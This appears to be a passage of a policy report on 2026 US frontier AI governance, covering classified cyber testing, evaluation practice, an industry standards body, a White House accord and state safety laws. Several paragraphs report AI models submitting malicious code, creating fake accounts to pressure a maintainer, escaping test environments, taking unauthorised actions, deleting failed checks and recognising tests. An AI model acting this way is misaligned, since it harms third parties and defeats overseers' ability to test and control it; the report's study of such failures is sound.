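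Interpretations of the sentence about the NSA's director differ. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director power both to set the standard and to decide whether a given model meets it. A Republican senator's letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), says that the agencies set the threshold jointly and that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording best fits a power to set the threshold. On individual models, the order provides only that developers engage "the Federal Government".

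The voluntary framework might settle the point, but the White House has kept it secret. On 3 August, the first Monday after the order's 60-day deadline, the White House announced that it had finalised the framework. It did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). The administration has also not explained how it will monitor the voluntary safety accord that leading developers joined that month.

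Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the order is voluntary in form but builds significant institutional architecture. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, Lutnick used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026), which supports the administration's approach, reports that Lutnick acted after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' cyber capabilities. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The Commerce Department allowed selected partners to regain access on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June.

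The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, SC Magazine UK reported. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety and governance worldwide. This volatility gives developers a reason to join the voluntary framework, because a sudden export control can cut them off from every foreign customer, whereas giving the government early access takes up to a month.

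The framework has a gap that the America First Policy Institute calls the undisclosed-models loophole. The 30-day window applies only to models that a developer plans to release outside the company. Developers use their newest models internally first, and the institute estimates that in early 2026 these were about two months ahead of any public model. A company that never releases a model, such as Safe Superintelligence, does not have to show the government anything. The institute proposes that developers disclose any model that matches or beats their own best on the classified benchmark, at any stage of development. Testing would then happen closer to when staff start relying on a model for research, but the benchmark would still measure only cyber skills, not whether the model deceives its developer.

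### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's two roles leave nobody outside the agency to catch its errors. It also points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company the government rejects can't tell why. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would test. But they depend on defence contracts, and the NSA is part of the Department of War, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of industry.

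Supporters of secrecy argue that a good cyber test is in effect a collection of working attack problems, and that its results show which model can solve them. The America First Policy Institute reports that officials worried about military intelligence services in China and Russia using Anthropic's models. Keeping the questions private also reduces the risk that a developer will train a model on them, or on similar ones, which would raise its score without a matching gain in ability.

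Even advocates of openness accept part of this. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency but would still withhold sensitive data on cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, as well as details of successful attacks on safeguards. The main disagreement is over whether to publish the criteria, the scores and the names of the models. Senator Budd accepts the NSA's role and the danger of foreign theft, yet wants the centre to publish its research "to the extent possible", partly because he thinks work such as its published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helps American businesses avoid unsafe products. When the White House stopped the reports, it also gave up this way of publicising such flaws.

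The American benchmark may be the most demanding cyber test in existence, but it can't become a standard for anyone else while it is classified, which is another problem that neither side discusses much. An ISO committee can't adopt a threshold it can't read, a foreign institute can't repeat the test, and a judge can hardly treat it as evidence of what a careful developer does.

The centre still publishes on methods. In November 2026 it released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801, 2026), with comments open until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with what they could manage using, for example, an internet search. In July, NIST as a whole launched a programme that grades models' performance in selected areas using data it keeps to itself, according to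 *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Outsiders can therefore learn how the American government thinks they should test a model, but not what the centre found in its own tests.

### The institute network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also works mainly on methods. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed the name after meeting in San Diego in late 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that the UK would coordinate the network.

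Washington may not be solely responsible for the removal of "safety" from the network's name. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American centre dropped the word in June. Canada and Singapore still have AI safety institutes. The United States stayed in the network under the new name, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* publicised the practices the network's members had agreed on.

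In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) and covers tests that software can score without a person judging each answer. Much of it refers the reader to NIST AI 800-2, an American draft on the same subject.

The evaluator first writes down the test's purpose and exactly what it should measure. If the purpose is to assess cyber misuse risk, for example, the test might measure a model's ability to find a particular kind of software flaw. The evaluator then checks whether each existing benchmark measures the right thing, whether its questions have leaked into training data, and whether the best models already score too high for it to distinguish between them.

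The next step is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. An evaluator may rewrite prompts or let the model reason for longer, but must not do this on the questions used for the reported score. The network suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the result. With a benchmark of 200 questions, the evaluator might adjust the prompts on 150 and report the score on roughly 50 that nobody had looked at. If the same questions are used for both, the prompts may fit those questions too closely, and the score may overstate the model's general ability. The network lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

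The evaluator should also run each question several times, record every setting and whether the safeguards were on, keep full logs, and report the score's uncertainty. If software grades the answers, the evaluator should check a sample of its grades against human judgements. Somebody also has to read transcripts, because a model may have cheated by looking up the answers online or deleting a check it failed.

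One instruction directly relevant to alignment is that evaluators should report when a model writes that it thinks it is in a test, and discuss whether the result still holds. The document warns that a model may recognise the test without mentioning it, and describes measuring this as an open research question.

The July document excludes other alignment tests, including propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. It also excludes tests of agents (models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own), attacks on safeguards, and studies of uplift. A developer could therefore follow the whole document and learn little about whether a model would try to evade control. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it gives no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. UK AISI's *International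 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the members will turn to agents next.

### Britain's published results and unequal access

Britain's institute tests for such behaviour and publishes its findings, even when they embarrass it. In July 2026 it discovered that models in its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported no real-world harm.

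Its researchers then rebuilt the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers argue that a developer can't dismiss such behaviour as play-acting just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The American centre now publishes nothing comparable on a named model.

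This work depends on developers providing their models, and they have not given all institutes the same access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that in April 2026 the British institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, while Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, spoke with the company but got no direct access. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same with Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it. No national institute outside the EU could threaten to enforce access in this way.

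Britain's privileged position weakened in September. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited a Financial Times story that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. That week the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared a broader protectionist turn among American companies.

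The British government replied that its institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release just a week earlier, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. TNW concluded that withholding one model might be an isolated decision and that the next launch would show whether it was. Kelly (2026) reported on 25 September, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, that Anthropic had refused access for the second time in a month and that OpenAI might also withhold a model. Two refusals are a small sample, but they make a one-off oversight less likely.

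### Does this count as regime shifting?

The answers to the four questions about available venues, expected gain, intent and pressure differ among the American changes. The 2025 mandate comes closest to regime shifting. The United States could work through its own centre, the network and the standards committees, and Lutnick showed an intent to change rules made elsewhere when he said publicly that the aim was to resist foreign regulation and dominate international standards.

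Pressure on the other venues is harder to show. The network changed its name about six months after the American institute did, and its best practice document draws heavily on an American draft. But Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the United States did, and the members may have used NIST's text because it was the most complete available. This assessment would change if a negotiating record showed that other members gave up work on propensity tests to keep the United States in the network.

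The 2026 changes look more like ordinary reorganisation. The president could choose between Commerce and the NSA, which offered secrecy and expertise in hacking, but the reasons on record are national security and poor coordination with Commerce. Neither concerns the rules of another country or body. Commerce was dropped and then restored between the May draft and the signed order, which suggests that departments were competing for a role. De Bièvre and Thomann similarly trace some forum shopping to the specialisation of government agencies. The changes still left foreign institutes unable to see the American results.

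Anthropic's decisions on access fit forum shopping better than regime shifting, if they were strategic at all. Another tester was available, and the company had more to gain from Washington than from London. The US government had just cut off Anthropic's foreign users, and IT Pro reported that the company offered Washington expanded early access to get the controls lifted. The British institute can't punish a refusal, and in August it had caught Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions. But it had also caught OpenAI's agents doing so, and OpenAI still submitted GPT-6 Astra afterwards, so a wish to avoid a critical tester doesn't fully explain the difference. Legal caution after the export controls would explain it equally well. Without a statement from Anthropic, the motive remains unproven.

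Britain is under more visible pressure. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the national institute beyond the next two years "unserious", TNW reported. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, instead called on governments to make independent testing mandatory.

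## The developers' plan for a standards authority of their own

While some national institutes were losing early access to new models, the largest American developers were discussing a standards body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI under US government oversight. Such an organisation is run by industry and sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a public regulator. By late September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to found one without the government.

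### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. Any model that met the thresholds would count as frontier-class, including foreign models and those anyone can download. Less capable models from start-ups or universities would be exempt.

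Developers would at first voluntarily give the body access to their frontier models for up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed six weeks earlier. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields, and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security was involved. They could also test agents for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", developers would have to pass it before deploying a frontier model in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown by developers.

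Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to pay for top researchers and a lot of computing power. The developers would also help write the first tests, which their own models would have to take. Hassabis wanted the body eventually to write its own tests and keep the questions secret, so that companies could not tailor their models to them.

In the essay, Hassabis wrote only that the board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he envisaged an independent majority. He did not name the federal agency that would supervise the body, although the comparison with FINRA depends heavily on that agency.

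Hassabis told Axios that the administration's crackdown on Anthropic's models in June, which followed no established procedure, had been "a bit of a wake-up call". By the time the essay appeared, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory heads and European officials, and he wanted the body running before the end of the year. A week later Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that support was building.

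The other two companies' leaders wanted different models. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In July, all three leaders wanted governments involved, but Amodei's version was considerably stricter than Hassabis's.

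### From a federal body to a private one

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed the work and said the idea came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

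The developers first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order would have provided it but did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead with their own standards authority and hoped to open it in late 2026 or early 2027.

The new body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Stan lists three functions that emerged from the reporting:

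- setting standards for testing models before release;
- setting standards for reporting safety incidents;
- certifying outside auditors.

Incident reporting had become urgent by then. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models being tested reached systems outside the test environment. A common standard could specify which events a company must report, to whom and how quickly. Certification would determine which auditors count as competent and independent, which companies otherwise judge for themselves when they hire one.

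The list omits testing models, although that was the core of Hassabis's proposal. A body that writes the method and approves the auditors can be much smaller and needs far less computing than one that runs the tests, but it also learns less. Auditors may work under confidentiality terms, and unless the authority requires them to share their results, it will not know whether its method catches dangerous models.

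Most importantly, the companies had not decided how the authority would enforce its standards. They also had not chosen a chief executive, though members of the working group had considered several well-known figures. Anonymous sources gave these details to The Information, and Stan's outlet had not independently verified them.

### What the plan keeps of FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, monitors markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by members' fees. It operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

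Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that dislikes FINRA's rules therefore can't resign and keep trading. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Minor changes can take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them.

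FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its hearing panels can fine, suspend or expel a firm and bar individuals from the industry. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion generally ends a firm's business with the public, which makes the smaller penalties credible.

American courts treat the SEC's supervision as essential. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The judges thought the procedure probably gave a private body too much unsupervised government power.

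Supervision also affects how far antitrust law applies. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable for ordering its members to cut off outside brokers' telephone connections without a hearing. One reason was that the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let exchanges fix commission rates because the SEC supervised those rates.

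| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | Standards Authority as reported, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory by law | Voluntary review at first; later a pass becomes a condition of US deployment | Voluntary, because no law requires it |
| Government's role | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | Federal oversight, by an agency he did not name | None |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's own examiners | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Outside auditors whom the authority certifies |
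| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bars on individuals | Exclusion from the US market in the later phase | Unsettled |

The authority would copy the parts of FINRA that an industry can build by itself. The companies can found the body, write its standards and certify auditors, which loosely resembles FINRA's licensing of professionals. They can't make membership compulsory, and they have given up on government approval of the rules, at least for now. They could still write fines and expulsion into a membership contract, but a member could leave to avoid a fine, and an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

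Stronger enforcement would have to come from customers' contracts, insurers or a statute that refers to the authority's standards. Until one of these is in place, a developer that ignored the authority would mainly risk bad publicity.

The loss of oversight also makes the most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal legally riskier. If three competitors agree through a private body to delay new products, they invite an antitrust case, whatever their motives. Government supervision might have given them some protection. A standard for reporting incidents carries much less antitrust risk, which may push the authority towards its less demanding tasks.

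### The Joint Commitment

Five days after the report of the private plan, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about it at a state dinner the week before. Meta was not one of the three companies behind the planned authority. The accord gave Meta, Nvidia and xAI a place in rule-making that they did not have in the authority, though no evidence shows that Zuckerberg wrote it for that purpose.

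Each signatory promised to take four steps. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the wording, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the whole:

1. Put in place "robust internal controls" that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
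2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all these people and oversee the repairs.

Parts of the plan are stricter than the executive order, because the controls would cover alignment as well as cyber skills and would apply to models that a company never releases.

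However, each company decides what "robust" means, sets its own thresholds, and picks and pays its auditor. The auditor reports its findings to the company's board, and none of the four steps requires the company to publish them or send them to a regulator. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which overlaps with the planned authority's work. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these measures in some form.

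Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That agency can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a developer that advertised an audit it never commissioned. The agency would have to choose to bring the case, which would address the false claim rather than the unsafe model.

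The accord had no dates until December. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the signatories had agreed with its task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
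| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and announce a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into force and try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review |

The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies are to hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor hired that early can point out weak standards before the company adopts them, but if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be assessing its own advice.

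If the Standards Authority opens in early 2027, the accord's signatories will already have chosen auditors that it has not certified. It could then certify those firms or ask its founders to replace them. The accord may therefore influence the authority's rules on auditors before the authority has written any. Another text in the field, the Dumfries House Principles, also appeared in December 2026.

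Reactions to the accord were mixed. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions about frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of relying so much on self-policing and told Rugaber and colleagues that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improved. Even Amodei, who signed the accord, said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

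### OpenAI's appeals in September

OpenAI took part in both the private plan and the accord, and it was asking for rules elsewhere in the same month:

- On 15 September it confirmed its work on the industry body.
- On 23 September Altman promised the UN Security Council a slower pace at OpenAI and asked for frontier standards at both national and international level.
- By 28 September it had also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, Stan reported.
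- On 29 September its president, Greg Brockman, signed the Joint Commitment.

The Security Council can bind the UN's member states, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a resolution. Congress can pass laws that bind OpenAI directly. The industry body can bind only companies that agree to join. OpenAI appealed to all three, and it had the most control over the result in the industry body, which was the weakest of them.

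This could be forum shopping, since a company that backs several processes can later put its effort into the mildest. The requests are still compatible, because international standards need national governments to apply them, and those governments could use an industry body's test methods. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents existing arrangements as building blocks, including testing by the US centre (then still called CAISI), the European code of practice, work with the British institute, and state laws in California, New York and Illinois.

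The same list could support a claim that OpenAI already does enough. Better evidence of forum shopping would be OpenAI telling one venue to hold back because another was handling the subject, or supporting a duty in New York while opposing the same duty in Washington. The September appeals contain nothing of that kind, but they do show that a large developer can take part in every venue at once, which few of its critics have the staff to do.

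### The lightest venue or a gap in government

Critics of the private authority suspect the developers of choosing the venue that would constrain them least. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with the three founders, so it has a commercial reason to complain. But the concern is reasonable, because the companies that start a body can write its voting rules and choose its first benchmarks, and rivals who join later must accept both.

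Stan reported that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised self-regulation that month. Commenting on the accord, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. On this view, a committee of competitors can improve their procedures but does not change their reasons to hurry.

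The developers reply that the government left a gap. Hassabis argued in the essay that the race was outpacing scientists' understanding, and he offered a design that the federal government could later make mandatory. The order of events supports the companies, because they asked for federal oversight first and dropped that request only after the draft order had stalled. Companies looking for the weakest possible regulator would have had little reason to ask for a federal one unless they expected to control it or knew the request would fail, and nothing on record points to either.

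Anthropic's other positions also suggest that it is not looking for the most lenient venue. Amodei wanted an agency that could block releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic opposes letting Congress override state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal, which would require developers to publish test results and regular risk reports. Anthropic risks little by holding these positions while Congress is deadlocked, but abandoning them would be embarrassing if a serious bill came up for a vote.

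The other route, federal legislation, was largely closed. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose it, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress "elusive". Diplomacy was not much quicker. On 22 September, the EU and 21 countries issued a joint statement calling for international oversight of frontier AI, but it did not create a body to carry out that oversight.

Still, the gap was narrower than the developers imply. California and New York had already legislated on transparency, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the US centre was still testing models with developers' consent. The companies also had an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But they lacked a federal process with predictable rules, which the authority can't provide without the government's agreement. A developer could follow all the authority's standards and still face an unexpected export control like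 the one that affected Anthropic in June.

On balance, the gap better explains why the companies started, and the wish for a light regime plausibly explains why enforcement is still missing. The stalled order kept them from getting a federal supervisor, but they could still have agreed to an independent board majority, publication of audit results or contractual fines. They may yet do so, since the plan was unfinished in September. If they launch the authority without any of these, the critics' case becomes much stronger.

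Founding such a body is what Morse and Keohane call competitive regime creation. It is not yet strategic inconsistency, because the authority has published no rules that could conflict with another body's. No other venue is known to have changed course in response to it. The timing of the Joint Commitment suggests that the authority may have influenced it, but the text reportedly originated with Zuckerberg and a state dinner.

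Even a weak authority could influence later legislation. The signatories of the accord wrote that it might make sense, over time, to turn their four steps into law, and legislators who want to do that will need definitions of an adequate test and a qualified auditor. If the authority has the only detailed definitions, its founders will in effect have written part of the statute. If the companies then ask for certification by their own authority to replace duties under state law, they will find it hard to rebut the charge that they chose the venue with the lightest requirements. If they ask Congress to put a regulator above the authority, they will be returning to the design Hassabis proposed in July.

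## State laws in California, New York and Illinois and the push for federal standards

In August 2025, a year before the developers planned an authority of their own, OpenAI asked California to count membership of other schemes as compliance with state law. The state's legislature was then considering a bill on frontier AI. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer made the request in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter in effect proposed a deference clause, a provision under which one body accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted deference clauses, all much narrower than the one OpenAI wanted.

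### OpenAI's request

Lehane asked the state to treat frontier developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. His examples were the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show they meet the AI Act, and the US testing centre, then called CAISI. OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the code, and it had committed to letting CAISI evaluate its models' national-security capabilities.

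Lehane's main reason was duplication, since the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. He also wanted to avoid inconsistency between the two. He argued that national bodies can carry out tests that a state can't, because some tests require sensitive information and security expertise. He added that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if their US competitors had to follow inconsistent ones. He wanted the state to spare small developers the costlier duties. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) described the choice as between clear national standards and a patchwork drawn from some 1,000 state bills.

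Lehane was right about testing, but the bill that became law required developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and did not require California's officials to test models. A testing agreement of the kind he described doesn't give the public a safety plan to read or protect an employee who reports a danger. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the request "regulatory arbitrage" presented as harmonisation. It was partly both, because it would have relieved OpenAI of duplicate paperwork and also of duties that the other schemes lacked.

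### California's SB 53

Newsom signed the bill seven weeks later, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.

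A large developer must publish a safety framework on ten subjects. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade its oversight. The developer publishes summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

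The framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't list the standards that qualify, and no official has to approve the developer's selection. However, the developer must comply with its own framework. If it commits there to a particular ISO standard and then stops following it, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A voluntary standard becomes binding on a developer that promises to follow it, so developers have a reason to limit their commitments.

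The deference clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, and it works in five steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting rules must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal text declares this to the office.
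3. California then treats the developer as compliant with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones.
4. If the developer fails to meet them, it has violated California law.
5. If the federal text stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

Under the fourth step, even a federal guidance document that binds nobody becomes enforceable against a developer that has chosen it.

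SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement counted as such a contract and forbade disclosing the results, the developer could probably leave them out of its public report. It would still have to meet the law's other requirements. California's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, taking account of thresholds in international standards and federal law, and recommend changes to the legislature.

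OpenAI therefore did not get what it asked for. It had other venues open to it, stood to gain, and stated its aim in the letter, but there is no evidence that the letter changed the bill. The July 2025 version required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but the enacted law does not. OpenAI didn't mention audits in the letter, so the timing is weak evidence that the letter led to this change. Asking to be judged under a preferred set of rules is forum shopping, though Lehane also hoped that California's approach would become a model for other states. That would have moved rule-making out of the states more generally, which is closer to regime shifting.

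### New York and Illinois

In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. New York has since followed it. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 required developers to have reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that replaced this text with language close to California's (BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026)). The two states' laws are now much more alike, but New York no longer has a rule against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

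The New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and requires developers' frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. It is slightly stricter in places, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California asks how they approach it. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners with a new state office and pay a share of the office's costs.

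Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. He said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. The act again uses California's thresholds and covers the same subjects. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 1 January 2028.

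The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. This is narrower than checking whether a model is safe, because the developer writes the framework. A company with a modest framework that it follows carefully should pass. Within that limit, the conditions are fairly strict:

- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
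- The auditor must have experience of working with specialists in frontier-model safety.
- The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises and forbid copying or notes.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Unlike under September's Joint Commitment, the public will at least learn whether the auditor found material deviations.

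The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not specify whose. The phrase has a settled meaning in financial auditing but very little in frontier AI. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would certify auditors. If it opens in early 2027, it will have about a year to publish a method before the Illinois duty begins. A court or the Attorney General could then treat that method as generally accepted, even though no legislator had voted for it.

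| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Federal texts that can replace state duties | Laws, regulations or guidance with equivalent or stricter incident reporting | The same | The same, if they also address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require equivalent or stricter audits |
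| State duties they replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Who judges equivalence | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, after consulting the Attorney General |
| State must get copies of federal incident reports | No | Yes | No |
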